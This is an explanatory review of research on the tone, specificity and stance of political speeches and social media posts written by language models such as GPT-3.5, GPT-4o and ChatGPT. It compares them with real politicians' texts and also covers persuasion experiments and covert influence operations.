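# The neutral register of AI-generated political speech and what it means for persuasion and influence operations

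## What a neutral political register is

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Through chatbots such as ChatGPT, anyone can now use one to draft a campaign speech or a thousand replies to a politician's post. Researchers who study such text have relied on stylometry, which analyzes writing style by counting words and word classes and measuring sentence lengths. They want to know whether the models have their own political register. A register is the way of writing typical of a situation, such as a formal address or a social media reply.

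Much of the discussion starts from a finding about one early model, GPT-3.5. In *GPT as ghostwriter at the White House*, Savoy (2024) had the model write State of the Union addresses in the style of four American presidents. Savoy concluded that the speeches took no divisive position and avoided both specific examples and any argument that could cause clear disagreement.

Savoy calls this manner "neutral", using the word broadly. The same speeches were full of positive feeling and words like "freedom" and "nation", so they were not neutral in the way a referee or a court reporter is. It helps to separate the meanings of "neutral" before asking whether the finding holds up.

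### Tone, specificity and stance

A text has a measured tone if its wording contains little anger, blame or insult, whatever position it takes. A measured text can be cheerful. Specificity is the extent to which a text names people, places, dates, figures and particular cases. Stance avoidance is declining to take a side on a question that divides the audience.

These can come apart completely, as an invented passage on the minimum wage shows. Suppose a state legislator writes:

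> The state should raise its minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour next January. A full-time cashier in Millbrook would earn about $6,200 more a year, and her employer has ten months to prepare.

The legislator insults nobody, gives figures, and plainly wants the rise. Now change only the tone:

> The cowards in the statehouse must raise the minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour next January. Greedy bosses are robbing a full-time cashier in Millbrook of about $6,200 a year, and they still get ten months to prepare.

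The demand and the numbers are the same as before. Go back to the calm version and take out the particulars instead:

> The state should raise its minimum wage. Working people would earn more, and employers would have time to prepare.

That is still calm and still in favor. Finally, keep the calm and the figures of the original and remove the side:

> The legislature will vote on raising the minimum wage from $12 to $15 an hour next January. Supporters point to the $6,200 a year that a full-time cashier in Millbrook would gain; opponents doubt that the shop that employs her can prepare in ten months.

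Three of these four passages are calm, and two of those three support the wage rise. A program that counted angry words would score the legislator's original and the even-handed summary alike, although the original is advocacy. So a low count of angry words is very weak evidence that a text is impartial.

Savoy describes text that is calm, vague and without a side all at once, which fits none of the four. On this subject, such text might read, "Together we will honor the dignity of work and build an economy in which every family can thrive." But if the bill's sponsor says this on the day of the vote, the audience will hear an argument for the bill. The even-handed summary could also tilt, without any change of manner, if its writer gave the supporters three strong figures and the opponents one weak one. Stance is the hardest of the three to measure because it depends on the setting and on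 what the writer leaves out. Software can count insults and place names, but someone still has to judge which question divides the audience and which side the text helps.

### Agreeable rhetoric before language models

Politicians had reasons to write in a neutral register long before AI. The political scientist Donald Stokes supplied the standard vocabulary in *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (1963), a critique of the economist Anthony Downs. In Downs's model, parties stand at points on a line from left to right and each voter picks the nearest one. With two parties, both end up close to the median voter, who has half the electorate on either side. Stokes objected that voters often react instead to a party's connection with something that everybody likes or everybody dislikes.

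Stokes distinguished valence issues, on which nearly everyone wants the same end, from position issues, on which people want different ends or policies. Magyar, Wagner and Zur (2023), in *Party strategies*, illustrate the difference with the economy. All voters prefer a strong economy to a weak one, so the state of the economy is a valence issue, but whether to strengthen it by raising taxes and benefits or by cutting both is a position issue. Curini (2018), in *Corruption, Ideology, and Populism*, classes crime, growth and honesty in government as valence issues, and the welfare state and gay marriage as position issues.

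Valence and position issues are not always easy to tell apart. Stokes noted that earlier scholars' descriptions of "style issues" sounded much like valence issues, yet people wanted opposite things on many of their examples, including Prohibition. A single subject can also supply both kinds. The idea that work should pay enough to live on is close to a valence issue, while a minimum wage of $15 an hour next January is a position issue. A speechwriter can move from the second to the first without changing the subject, for example by replacing the wage figure with "the dignity of work."

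Talk about valence issues is still political. When everyone wants the same end, parties compete over who can deliver it, so "we will keep the economy strong" is a claim to competence and an implied comparison with the other side. Curini's model also predicts that two rivals gain more from such talk the closer they stand on policy, because praising their own program comes close to praising their opponent's. Parties can also benefit from being vague about their positions, and Magyar and colleagues describe them choosing which to emphasize and which to blur. Stokes notes in a footnote that Norway's agrarian party and the Catholic party of Germany before Hitler both called themselves the "Center" party. The name was neutral on the main line of conflict, which encouraged voters to forget that conflict and rally to the party's own cause.

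Critics of propaganda had noticed the same habit a generation before Stokes, and it worried them more. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis' *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937), a newsletter essay from an American body that taught the public to recognize manipulation, listed seven common devices. One was the "glittering generality", a phrase that went back to American arguments over slavery in the 1850s. The propagandist ties a program to "virtue words" such as truth, freedom, progress or democracy, and the audience approves of the program without examining the evidence. The Institute paired it with name-calling, which uses bad words to make people reject something without examining it. Unlike name-calling, a glittering generality keeps a measured tone, but it gives up specificity.

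A neutral register can still take a stance. The Institute's examples were "the right to work" and "social justice". Both sound like things nobody could oppose, but either could be used to promote a program for settling conflicts between labor and capital that listeners would reject if they examined it. Propaganda Critic's *Glittering Generalities*, a web page on such techniques, quotes a passage explaining that virtue words are dangerous because they "mean different things to different people". Two listeners with opposite views can therefore both be satisfied by the same phrase.

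"Freedom" appears both on the Institute's list and among Savoy's examples of the vocabulary that GPT favored. The Institute treats virtue words as an appeal to emotion, so it would consider a speech full of them emotional. Savoy, however, found that GPT's speeches read like a report without any real pitch. Both may be right about their own material. A word that stirred a crowd in 1937 may not move a reader who has seen it in many speeches since, and counting words can't show whether it does.

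### Campaigning, influence operations and disinformation

Most glittering generalities have a named source. A candidate who uses them is campaigning, which means arguing openly for a party, a person or a policy. Speech can be vague, unfair or even untrue and still count as campaigning. Governments and AI companies reserve other terms for conduct that involves falsehood or concealment.

The European Commission's *European democracy action plan* (2020) defines misinformation as false or misleading content that people share without meaning harm. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive, or for economic or political gain, and that may harm the public. The plan defines influence operations separately, as coordinated efforts by domestic or foreign actors to influence an audience through a range of deceptive means. OpenAI investigates such operations when they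 use its models. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) emphasizes concealment, describing actors who try to manipulate opinion or political outcomes without revealing their true identity or intentions. Both definitions describe a coordinated attempt to sway a public while hiding who is behind it.

Falsehood and concealment do not always occur together. A senator who lies under her own name is spreading disinformation but not running an influence operation, while a covert network can run one using only true statements. Wardle (2019) calls genuine information shared to cause harm "malinformation."

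None of these definitions depends on style, and the Russian campaign illustrates why they shouldn't. Its centerpiece was the website of a self-described "expert community" in Israel. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. An article on migration governance, for example, was attributed to an Australian professor of food science. The articles were often real scholarship in a scholarly register, and the deception lay in their supposed authorship and their purpose. The site also carried country reports that veered into polemic, including one that accused France's leadership of selling the country off in parts. A filter for angry language would have caught some of these reports but missed the copied articles. Neither the articles nor the reports came from OpenAI's models, which the operators used mainly to write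 posts promoting the site.

An operation can just as easily use opinions that people sincerely hold. In another case from 2026, OpenAI found that operators linked to China had joined an American argument about data centers and played on existing worries over energy prices. A resident who posted the same complaint would have been taking part in local politics, but the operators were hiding their identities and motives.

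### How researchers measure persuasion

A persuasion effect is the difference in attitude between people who saw a message and a comparison group that did not. To estimate one, a researcher might recruit 2,000 people and randomly assign half to read the legislator's first passage on the minimum wage and half to read something unrelated or nothing. Everyone then rates, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agree that the minimum wage should rise to $15. If the first group averages 58 and the second 55, the estimated effect is 3 points.

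Random assignment separates the effect of a speech from the opinions its readers already held. People who choose to read a speech about wages probably had views on wages already, so comparing them with non-readers would mix the two. When groups are formed at random, they differ on average only in what they read.

Chance also makes the estimate noisy. Suppose answers to the wage question have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is plausible for a divisive subject. With two groups of 1,000, the margin of error is about 2.6 points in either direction, so the true effect behind that 3-point estimate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 5.6 points.

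Testing the effect of register is harder still. If the comparison group reads nothing, the experiment measures the effect of the whole message, including its argument. To isolate tone, the researcher has to compare a calm version with an angry one that makes the same demand and uses the same figures. The gap between those versions may well be smaller than the gap between either one and no message. With the same spread of answers, an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point gap takes roughly 14,000 readers per version, so a study of a few hundred people that reports "no difference" between two styles has ruled out very little.

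An attitude scale also captures only one of the things people mean when they call a text effective, a change in the reader's attitude. Another is the text's style, which is a property of its words, so Savoy could measure it without any readers. A third is the reader's impression of the speaker, such as whether the speaker seems sincere, human, or fair. This impression includes perceived impartiality, the belief, possibly mistaken, that the speaker does not favor a political side. A reader may find the even-handed summary fair and keep the same opinion, or dislike the angry version and distrust its author but still come away thinking about the cashier's $6,200. Evidence about one of these outcomes does not apply to the others without further testing.

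*Glittering Generalities* (Bauer, 2024) draws on the papers of the Institute for Propaganda Analysis to argue that the Institute's dispassionate, scientific manner masked progressive political aims. Clyde Miller, the education professor who co-founded it, wrote in a November 1937 letter that after some calm early newsletters the "more conservative readers" would be readier to accept analyses that might otherwise upset them. Two months later he admitted that some sympathetic readers found the newsletters "weak and innocuous". Nobody tested either view in a randomized experiment. Language models now produce far more calm political prose than the Institute did, and the question remains whether this register makes generated political text weak or makes it harder to resist and harder to notice.

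## Generated speeches compared with politicians' own

Programs wrote political speeches years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and the output of one early system was heated and specific. *Political Speech Generation* (Kassarnig, 2016) describes a system built from 53 debates in the US Congress in 2005. The user chose a party and whether the speech should support or oppose a bill. The system then added one word at a time, choosing from words that had followed the previous five in speeches of that kind. Because it reused phrases from real debates, it also reproduced names and attacks from them. One sample complains about lawyers who file class actions in Madison County, Illinois, and another accuses the Republican majority of "arrogance" and "pettiness". The samples also change subject often, sometimes within a sentence. On a scale from 0 to 3, Kassarnig gave them an average of 2.3 for grammar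 and 1.5 for content.

Speeches by large language models have nearly the opposite profile. They are coherent throughout, but Savoy found that they contain few names and little blame.

### GPT-3.5 as a presidential speechwriter

The State of the Union is the president's yearly address to Congress. For the first study, Savoy had GPT-3.5 write 31 of these addresses, to match the 31 real ones by Reagan, Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama. Each prompt included a well-known speech by the same president, other than a State of the Union, and asked for an address for a particular year in that president's style, with little indication of what it should contain. Savoy compared the results with the real addresses of those four presidents and of Trump and Biden, counting tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks).

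GPT-3.5 got the basics right. Its ten most frequent tokens were the same ten that the presidents used most, and it knew how to greet Congress and how to end with a blessing. But "we", counted together with "us" and "our", made up 6.0 percent of its tokens and only 3.8 percent of the presidents'. It also preferred long words. Those of six letters or more accounted for 37.4 percent of the generated text, against 27.7 percent of the real text. Most of Savoy's other measures put GPT-3.5 outside the whole range of the six presidents:

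| Share of tokens | GPT-3.5 | Six presidents, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| "We", "us", "our" | 6.02% | 2.46–3.97% |
| "He", "him", "his" | 0.01% | 0.11–0.59% |
| Proper names | 2.78% | 3.54–6.54% |
| Positive emotion words | 4.67% | 2.78–3.78% |
| Negative emotion words | 0.95% | 0.97–1.53% |
| Blame words | 0.20% | 0.39–0.60% |
| Certainty words | 4.76% | 5.94–6.86% |

The last four rows come from a program that counts how many words in a speech appear on each of several lists, regardless of context. Many of GPT-3.5's "positive" words begin with "challeng-" or "promis-", and many of Bush's begin with "secur-", so a sentence like "We face a grave challenge to our security" would score as positive twice. The certainty list includes "is", "was" and "will". GPT-3.5 used fewer verbs than any of the presidents, which probably explains part of its lower certainty score.

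The result for blame is more convincing. At GPT-3.5's rate, a speech of 1,200 tokens would contain two or three words of blame, compared with five to seven at the presidents' rates. Its speeches expressed negative emotion at almost the same rate as the mildest president's, but they were more cheerful and contained less blame.

Pronouns may be a better measure of specificity than names. Savoy's count of names includes words like "America" and "Congress", which don't tie a speech to anything in particular and largely account for Trump's high figure. "He" and "she" usually refer to somebody. At the presidents' rates, a full-length address contains roughly seven to forty uses of "he", "him" or "his", but GPT-3.5 used them only a handful of times in all 31 speeches. Savoy suggests that the model had difficulty matching a pronoun to the right person. A simpler explanation is that its speeches mentioned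 hardly any individuals.

### Overused words

To find each writer's characteristic vocabulary, Savoy used a Z score. It compares how often a word occurs in one writer's texts with how often it would occur there if everyone in the collection used it at the same rate:

Z = (observed count − expected count) / √(expected count × (1 − p))

Here p is the word's share of the whole collection, and the expected count is p times the number of tokens in that writer's texts. A Z near zero means the writer uses the word about as often as expected. Savoy calls a word overused when its Z passes a threshold such as 3.

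The reported totals give a Z score of about 19 for "we". GPT-3.5's speeches contain about 37,600 tokens and the presidents' speeches about 257,500. "We" makes up 6.0 percent of GPT-3.5's tokens and 3.8 percent of the presidents', or roughly 2,255 and 9,785 uses. Together that is 12,040 uses in about 295,100 tokens, so p is 4.08 percent and the expected count for GPT-3.5 is 1,534. The actual count is about 721 higher. Dividing that difference by the square root of 1,534 × 0.959, which is about 38, gives the Z score.

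The score of 19 overstates the evidence because the formula treats every word as an independent draw. Speakers repeat themselves ("we will build, we will defend"), and all the generated tokens came from 31 speeches by one model. The fact that none of the six presidents came near GPT-3.5's rate is stronger evidence. The score can also be high for words that are rare in both sets of speeches. For example, a word with 20 uses in the generated speeches and 30 in the much longer real ones would have an expected count of about 6 and a Z score above 5.

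The lists of overused words still show a clear contrast. In the speeches for Reagan, GPT-3.5 overused "principle", "commitment", "dedication" and "unwavering", while Reagan himself overused "Soviet", "defense" and "spending". For Clinton, the generated list includes "shared", "fostering" and "collaboration", and the real one includes "welfare", "child" and "crime". "Commitment" appears on three of the four generated lists. The generated words closely resemble the "virtue words" that the Institute for Propaganda Analysis warned about in 1937.

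The speeches GPT-3.5 generated cover the main subjects of a presidency but include far fewer particulars than the real ones. The generated list for Obama includes "healthcare", "affordable" and "broadband", and the one for Bush includes "terrorism" and "Iraqi". One sentence written for Bush gives the date of the September 11 attacks before calling them an attack on "our freedom, our values, and our way of life". But the real Bush list contains "Saddam", "Hussein" and "Qaida", while the generated one has "adversity", "resolve" and "resilience". Savoy's conclusion from the lists, that the speeches seem to stand outside time and place, is therefore slightly too strong.

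### Why the generated speeches cluster

Because word lists depend on someone's choice of words, Savoy also used intertextual distance, a measure by the French scholar Dominique Labbé that covers the entire vocabulary. The calculation scales the word counts of the longer text down to the length of the shorter one, adds up the absolute differences between the two texts' counts for every word, and divides the sum by twice the length of the shorter text. The result ranges from 0, when both texts use the same words at the same rates, to 1, when they share no words.

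"We will defend our freedom" and "we will defend our border" share four of their five words. "Freedom" and "border" each contribute a difference of 1, so the distance is 2 divided by 10, or 0.2. This means a fifth of the words in one text would have to change to match the other.

Savoy split each two-term president's addresses by term. The distance between Obama's two terms is 0.179, and for the other three presidents it is between 0.19 and 0.21. The speeches that GPT-3.5 wrote for Obama are about 0.33 from his own addresses in both terms, and are closer to the speeches it wrote for the other presidents. A tree diagram of all the distances places the generated speeches together at one end and the six presidents' own at the other.

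Differences in the use of "we" account for only a little of the distance between the generated speeches and the politicians' own. In the pooled figures, the gaps in frequency for the eight most common words add up to a distance of about 0.03. Most of the rest must come from less frequent words, including ones like "commitment" that GPT-3.5 used in the speeches it generated for several presidents.

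Text length doesn't explain the clustering either. The generated samples were much shorter than the real ones, and short samples tend to look further apart than long ones because chance affects their word counts more. Length alone should therefore make two generated samples look further apart than a generated sample and a real one, but they were closer together.

The speeches GPT-3.5 generated for Bush's first term fell between those for Reagan's two terms. Savoy attributes this to the example in the prompt, which dealt with the economy, taxes and defense, as Reagan had. The model's speeches differed from one president to the next, but far less than the presidents' own speeches differed from the model's.

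### GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3

Savoy (2024) soon repeated the comparison in *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?*, using 740 generated addresses. Half came from GPT-3.5 and half from the newer GPT-4o, with ten versions of each speech from each model. This time the prompt included the real address for the year in question and a short list of possible topics, such as deregulation and reduced taxes. OpenAI sent a warning that the requests broke its rules on political campaigning.

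| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Six presidents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We", "us", "our" | 6.93% | 8.30% | 4.22% |
| "She" and "he" words | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.41% |
| Positive emotion words | 7.34% | 7.21% | 4.33% |
| Negative emotion words | 1.27% | 0.99% | 2.11% |
| Words of six letters or more | 40.1% | 37.8% | 28.7% |
| Average sentence length, in words | 21.6 | 20.0 | 19.5 |

These percentages are higher than those in the first study partly because Savoy excluded numbers and punctuation from the count this time. The 8.3 percent for "we" should therefore be compared with the presidents' 4.2 percent in this study, not the earlier 3.8 percent.

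GPT-4o came closer to the presidents in sentence length and slightly closer in word length, but it moved further from them in its use of "we" and of negative emotion. It used about seven positive emotion words for every negative one, while the presidents used about two. On a 1-to-100 score of emotional tone, where higher is more positive, GPT-4o averaged 98.3, close to the maximum, and the presidents averaged 66.8.

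GPT-4o scored 9.7 on another summary measure, "authenticity", against 31.5 for the presidents. This score comes from word counts rather than listeners' judgments, and self-references raise it. GPT-4o used "I" and "my" less than any president did, so it was likely to score low.

The new tree diagram has three clusters, one for each model and one for the real presidents. Within GPT-4o's cluster, the speeches for Reagan, Bush and Trump form one group and those for Clinton, Obama and Biden another, so GPT-4o's vocabulary did differ by party. The model may have carried those words over from the prompts, which supplied the real addresses and partisan topics, but even then it probably did not remove all partisan content.

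Savoy added a third model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *Could generative AI become a ghostwriter for the US president?* (2025). Like the two GPT models, DeepSeek-v3 wrote speeches that were more optimistic and abstract than the real ones, but its speeches were closer to the presidents' own than those of either GPT model. The size of the gap therefore depends on the model, so GPT-3.5's profile is a poor guide to language models in general.

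### Length, sampling and occasion

In the first study, the generated speeches averaged about 1,200 tokens, roughly a sixth of the length of real addresses by the same presidents. In the follow-up, they were about a tenth as long as the real ones, averaging 494 tokens for GPT-3.5 and 645 for GPT-4o. Using percentages only partly corrects for this difference, because some parts of a speech don't shrink with its length. The greeting and blessing that Savoy quotes from one generated address, which are full of national symbols and goodwill, total 41 words. They would fill about 8 percent of a 494-word speech but 1 percent or less of a real one.

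Brevity affects specificity more directly, because a writer who cuts a 6,000-word address to 600 words will drop details such as the guest in the gallery and the name of her town. It would be fairer to ask the model for a full-length speech, or White House speechwriters for a 600-word one, but neither of Savoy's first two studies did this. Still, the follow-up prompt contained the whole real address, including the people it mentioned, and it is striking, even in a short text, that GPT-4o never wrote "she".

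The sampling settings also pushed the models toward stock phrases. In both studies, Savoy set a parameter called top-p to 0.4, which limits each choice to the few most likely next words. With this setting, a model will produce "unwavering commitment" more readily than an unusual phrase. *Decoding AI Authorship* (Alsadhan, 2026) is a useful check because it kept the models' original word probabilities. In that study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tweets in the style of Obama and Trump. On the 100-point tone score, GPT-4o's median was 96.7 as Obama and 75.8 as Trump, while the median for each man's real tweets was 20.2.

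So GPT-4o's cheerful tone was not just a product of Savoy's settings. But Gemini's imitation of Trump had a median of 3.2, well below the 20.2 of his real tweets. At least one system, then, was too negative when it imitated a harsh politician. The comparison is rough, because the generated tweets were all about economics and health care. It is also odd that two such different politicians have exactly the same median. The software probably assigns 20.2 to any tweet without emotion words.

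A further limitation is that State of the Union addresses are partly ceremonial, and presidents are more restrained in them than in other political speeches. Zhou, Meitus and colleagues (2024) found in *Quantifying the Uniqueness and Divisiveness of Presidential Discourse* that presidents and candidates mention their opponents in 20.6 percent of sentences in debates, 7.0 percent in campaign speeches and 0.8 percent in State of the Union addresses. The last figure is low partly because the researchers used a narrower definition of "opponent" for those addresses, but they also found much less hostile language there. Trump's ten most frequent insults and harsh adjectives appear about seven times per hundred sentences in his campaign speeches and about once per hundred in his State of the Union addresses.

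Savoy compared generated addresses with real ones of the same kind, which makes the comparison fair but limits how far the result applies. A model that is milder than presidents at their mildest might not be mild in a rally speech. For formal addresses, the evidence on tone is good, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were more positive than all six presidents, and greetings alone can't explain the gap. The evidence on specificity is fairly good for GPT-3.5 but weaker for GPT-4o, where it consists mostly of missing pronouns and frequent abstract nouns in speeches a tenth of the normal length.

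### Parliamentary texts by newer models

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini on written statements from the British parliament, and the Gemini model on motions from the Swedish parliament. They wanted to detect generated text in official records, so they needed reliable examples of both human and generated text. For the human examples, they took 1,400 texts per country from before chatbots were available to the public. For the generated examples, they had Gemini summarize each text and then had a model write a full version from the summary alone.

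The classifier is simple enough to inspect. It gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighboring words. A word with 30 uses in generated texts and 10 in human ones starts with a weight of (30 − 10) / (30 + 10), or +0.5, and training then adjusts the weights. To judge a new paragraph, the classifier adds up the weights and labels the paragraph generated if the total is zero or more. On paragraphs it had not seen, it was right 95 percent of the time in English and 97 percent in Swedish.

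These newer models still had a recognizable vocabulary in 2026, but the difference in length was much smaller than in Savoy's studies. Gemini's British texts averaged 59 percent of the length of the human ones, and GPT-5 mini's averaged 71 percent. However, the classifier sorts texts by any words that differ, and Suvanto and colleagues did not measure whether those words were vague, positive or impartial.

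The two British passages printed as examples fit Savoy's description. The generated one has the government working with partners "to promote peace and stability and to secure prosperity for our people". The human one reports on a meeting that marked 70 years of the international whaling convention and 30 years of the ban on commercial whaling, and states plainly that Britain opposes commercial whaling and made this clear at the meeting. But two passages on different subjects are only an illustration, and the method removes detail because a model working from a summary can include only the dates and names the summary preserved, unless it makes some up. An aide who gives a chatbot three bullet points creates the same problem. That may well be how vague text gets into a real parliament, but vague text generated from a summary is weak evidence of how specific these models would be with a full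 briefing.

### Whether the models avoid taking sides

Savoy's claim that the speeches avoid divisive positions has much weaker support than the claims about tone and specificity. The evidence was lists of overused words, and nobody had read the speeches and recorded which positions they took. Such a list can miss a position entirely. If every generated address had called once for a higher minimum wage, "commitment" would still have topped the list. A few of the listed words even hint at divisive positions. "Healthcare" and "affordable" were hardly neutral in a speech for Obama, whose health care law divided Congress along party lines.

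Zhou and colleagues measure divisive speech more directly, defining it as language meant to impugn and delegitimize its target. They started with ten words, including "stupid", "dishonest" and "disgrace", and used a model of word meanings to find 350 more with similar uses. Four researchers then judged every word and kept the 178 that at least three of them considered divisive in most political contexts. Savoy's blame list also includes words like "deceptive" and "incompetent", but Zhou and colleagues designed theirs specifically for political attacks and excluded words that people often use harmlessly.

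Zhou and colleagues applied the lexicon only to human speakers. Running it on generated speeches would be easy, but like any count of angry words, it would measure tone, not stance. It would also measure tone imperfectly. In the invented legislator's angry version, which includes "cowards" and "greedy bosses", it counts "greedy" but not "cowards". Real State of the Union addresses also contain so few of the lexicon's words that a generated address could hardly score much lower.

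Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas (2025), in *ParliaBench*, come closer to measuring political position. They generated about 28,000 speeches for members of the British parliament with five small open models, before and after extra training on real parliamentary speeches. They converted each generated speech, along with real speeches from across the political spectrum, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged the numbers for the real speeches at each orientation, from far left (−6) to far right (+6), and found the average that each generated speech most resembled. The score is that resemblance multiplied by 1 − d/12, where d is the distance between the intended orientation and the matched one.

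Suppose a speech generated for a far-left party most resembles the center, with a resemblance of 0.8. The distance between the far left and the center is 6, so the score falls to 0.4. A second measure compares the speech with the party's average speech. The extra training improved most of the study's measures, which suggests that the standard models missed some of what makes parliamentary speech sound real. But a speech can sound like a party's without supporting its positions. If Labour members talk about nurses more than Conservatives do, a speech about nurses may resemble Labour's average even if it proposes nothing for nurses.

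*ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) is the only one of these studies to code stance by hand, and it did so only for presuppositions, which are claims a speaker treats as already agreed. When the Italian opposition leader Elly Schlein speaks of "your inhuman decree", she takes for granted that the decree is inhuman instead of arguing it, which makes the claim harder to challenge.

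In February 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT-4 write eight speeches, two each for Schlein, Giorgia Meloni, Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen. The prompt described a rally, gave the opening lines of a real speech, and named immigration or the European Union as the subject. The real speeches came from rallies and party meetings, and the researchers cut them to about the same length as the generated ones. This avoids two of the problems with Savoy's comparison, the ceremonial occasion and the large difference in length. The researchers then marked the politically loaded presuppositions and coded each one as criticism of an opponent, praise of the speaker's own side, praise of someone else, or a stance on an issue.

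ChatGPT-4 used more of these presuppositions per thousand words than the politicians did, and mostly to take a stance, whereas the politicians used them about equally for stance-taking and criticism. ChatGPT-4 relied on verbs such as "defend", "protect" and "build", which imply that something is under threat or doesn't exist yet. Its two speeches for Schlein contain 17 uses of six such verbs, while her own, somewhat longer texts contain two. The objects of these verbs varied by politician. ChatGPT-4 had Le Pen call for a Europe that defends its borders and Schlein defend an open and multicultural Europe.

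The generated speeches take sides on immigration, one of the most divisive questions in European politics, and contain some criticism. In them, Le Pen complains that immigration policy is out of control, and Macron complains about the rise of populism. But these are complaints about trends, whereas the real Meloni promised to smash the "Euromonster" and the real Le Pen compared the European Union to the Soviet Union.

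Eight generated texts are a very small sample, and the coding was partly subjective. The two coders agreed only moderately on the purpose of presuppositions in Macron's and Schlein's real speeches, and they discarded the cases they couldn't settle. But Garassino and colleagues report a similar pattern in their earlier work with GPT-3.5, so it is less likely to be a fluke. The pattern suggests that Savoy partly mistook a lack of opponents in the speeches for a lack of positions. Stance avoidance remains unproven for every model in these studies, and ChatGPT-4, at least, took the side its prompt assigned.

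## Generated social media posts compared with real ones

Most political text online is shorter and ruder than a presidential address, so a model that writes mild speeches might still write harsh posts. *The Algorithmic Caricature* (Gunjan, Benabderrahmane and Rahwan, 2026) compares 1,789,406 posts about nine crises, from the COVID-19 pandemic to the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. ChatGPT wrote 566,936 of them, and the rest came from Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and YouTube. The generated posts were not neutral in tone and were more negative on average than the real ones. They were also more abstract and more similar to one another.

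### The nine-crisis audit

For each crisis, the researchers described the event to ChatGPT and asked it to write social media posts, without showing it any real ones. For some crises, they also gave it a political role or a role in the event. They used versions 4 and 5.5 with default settings between March 2025 and May 2026.

The sentiment scores come from VADER, a program with a list of words rated from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). VADER adds up the ratings of the words in a post, adjusts for things like negation, and converts the total s to a score between −1 and +1 with the formula s / √(s² + 15). A post whose words total −2 scores −0.46, and one whose words total −4 scores −0.72. The toxicity scores, which run from 0 to 1, come from toxic-bert, a neural network trained on online comments that people had labeled as insulting, threatening or otherwise abusive.

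Negative sentiment and toxicity do not always occur together. "Another family is grieving tonight. End this violence" has negative sentiment but attacks nobody, so its toxicity should be close to 0. "Great job, clowns" is an insult, but VADER would probably score it as positive because of "great".

| Crisis | Sentiment, real | Sentiment, generated | Toxicity, real | Toxicity, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
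| 2024 US election | 0.067 | −0.412 | 0.082 | 0.313 |
| January 6 Capitol attack | −0.017 | −0.382 | 0.095 | 0.188 |
| 2022 US midterm elections | 0.065 | −0.080 | 0.032 | 0.069 |
| 2020 US election | 0.012 | −0.360 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| COVID-19 pandemic | 0.078 | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| 2025 Utah shooting | −0.035 | −0.262 | 0.098 | 0.014 |
| *Dobbs* abortion ruling | 0.053 | 0.154 | 0.093 | 0.003 |
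| US-Iran war | −0.180 | −0.467 | 0.140 | 0.038 |
| 2020 Black Lives Matter protests | −0.077 | −0.285 | 0.154 | 0.002 |

The generated posts were more negative than the real ones for every crisis except the *Dobbs* ruling. Across all crises, their average sentiment was −0.215, against 0.018 for real posts. The real posts averaged close to neutral, but their scores had a standard deviation of 0.52, so strongly positive and strongly negative posts must have canceled each other out.

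These averages almost certainly come from samples of 1,500 real and 1,500 generated posts per crisis, because they match the gaps that Gunjan and colleagues report for such samples. Samples of that size are large enough for precise averages, but far smaller than 1.79 million posts. The overall figure for real posts matches an average of eight crises that excludes the Iran war, while the figure for generated posts seems to include it. Averaging the same eight crises for both gives about −0.20 for real posts and 0.018 for generated ones, so the finding still holds.

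Average toxicity was almost the same for posts generated by ChatGPT (0.079) and real ones (0.082), but the generated posts were more toxic in four crises and less toxic in the other five. All four concerned elections, if the attack on the Capitol is counted. Generated posts about the 2024 election were nearly four times as toxic as real ones, while those about the Black Lives Matter protests scored 0.002, compared with 0.154 for real posts.

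The protest posts were therefore negative in sentiment but measured in tone. Words like "violence" and "injustice" would lower a sentiment score without making a post hostile. The 2024 election posts were negative and hostile, so no single description of tone fits both sets.

Gunjan and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's safety training affects some subjects more than others. But they also varied the roles in their prompts from crisis to crisis, and a request to write as an angry partisan could raise toxicity even if safety training affected every subject equally. Separating these explanations would require comparing posts about the same crisis written with and without a role.

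### How uniform the generated posts were

Post length shows the largest difference in variety. The standard deviation was 55.9 words for real posts and 11.3 for generated ones, about a fifth as much.

A few very long posts can produce most of such a gap. Suppose 99 posts have 25 words each and one has 525. The mean is 30 words and the standard deviation is about 50, but without the long post the standard deviation would be zero. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data, excludes such extremes. It was 26 words for real posts and 15 for generated ones, or 42 percent less. For the pandemic, the Black Lives Matter protests and the *Dobbs* ruling, where all the real posts came from Twitter, the generated variance was between 31 and 55 percent of the real variance. The generated posts were therefore more uniform in length, but the 4 percent figure overstates the difference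 for a typical post.

Some of the real data also look wrong. The posts about the midterm elections supposedly came from Twitter in 2022, but they average 55 words with a standard deviation of 100. At the time, Twitter limited posts to 280 characters, or roughly 50 words, so many of these entries can't be single tweets.

Sentiment varied almost as much in the generated posts as in the real ones. The standard deviation was 0.458 for generated posts and 0.522 for real ones, so the generated variance was about 77 percent of the real variance. Within single crises, that percentage ranged from 30 for the Black Lives Matter protests to 115 for the Capitol attack.

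The evidence that the generated posts were abstract is weaker, because it comes from lists of words rather than a direct measure of specificity. Gunjan and colleagues ranked words and word pairs that were frequent in one set of posts and rarer elsewhere. They report that real posts used more names, slang and details of the event, while ChatGPT's used more abstract or dramatic political language. This resembles the contrast Savoy found in speeches.

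To compare crises, Gunjan and colleagues define the "Caricature Gap" as the absolute difference between the generated average and the real average on one measure. For sentiment, it ranges from 0.063 for the pandemic to about 0.48 for the 2024 election. The gap is easy to compute, but it doesn't show direction, so the unusually positive *Dobbs* posts count the same way as the negative posts about other crises. It also doesn't reflect spread. Real posts average 32 words, so if every generated post had 32 words, the gap in length would be almost zero.

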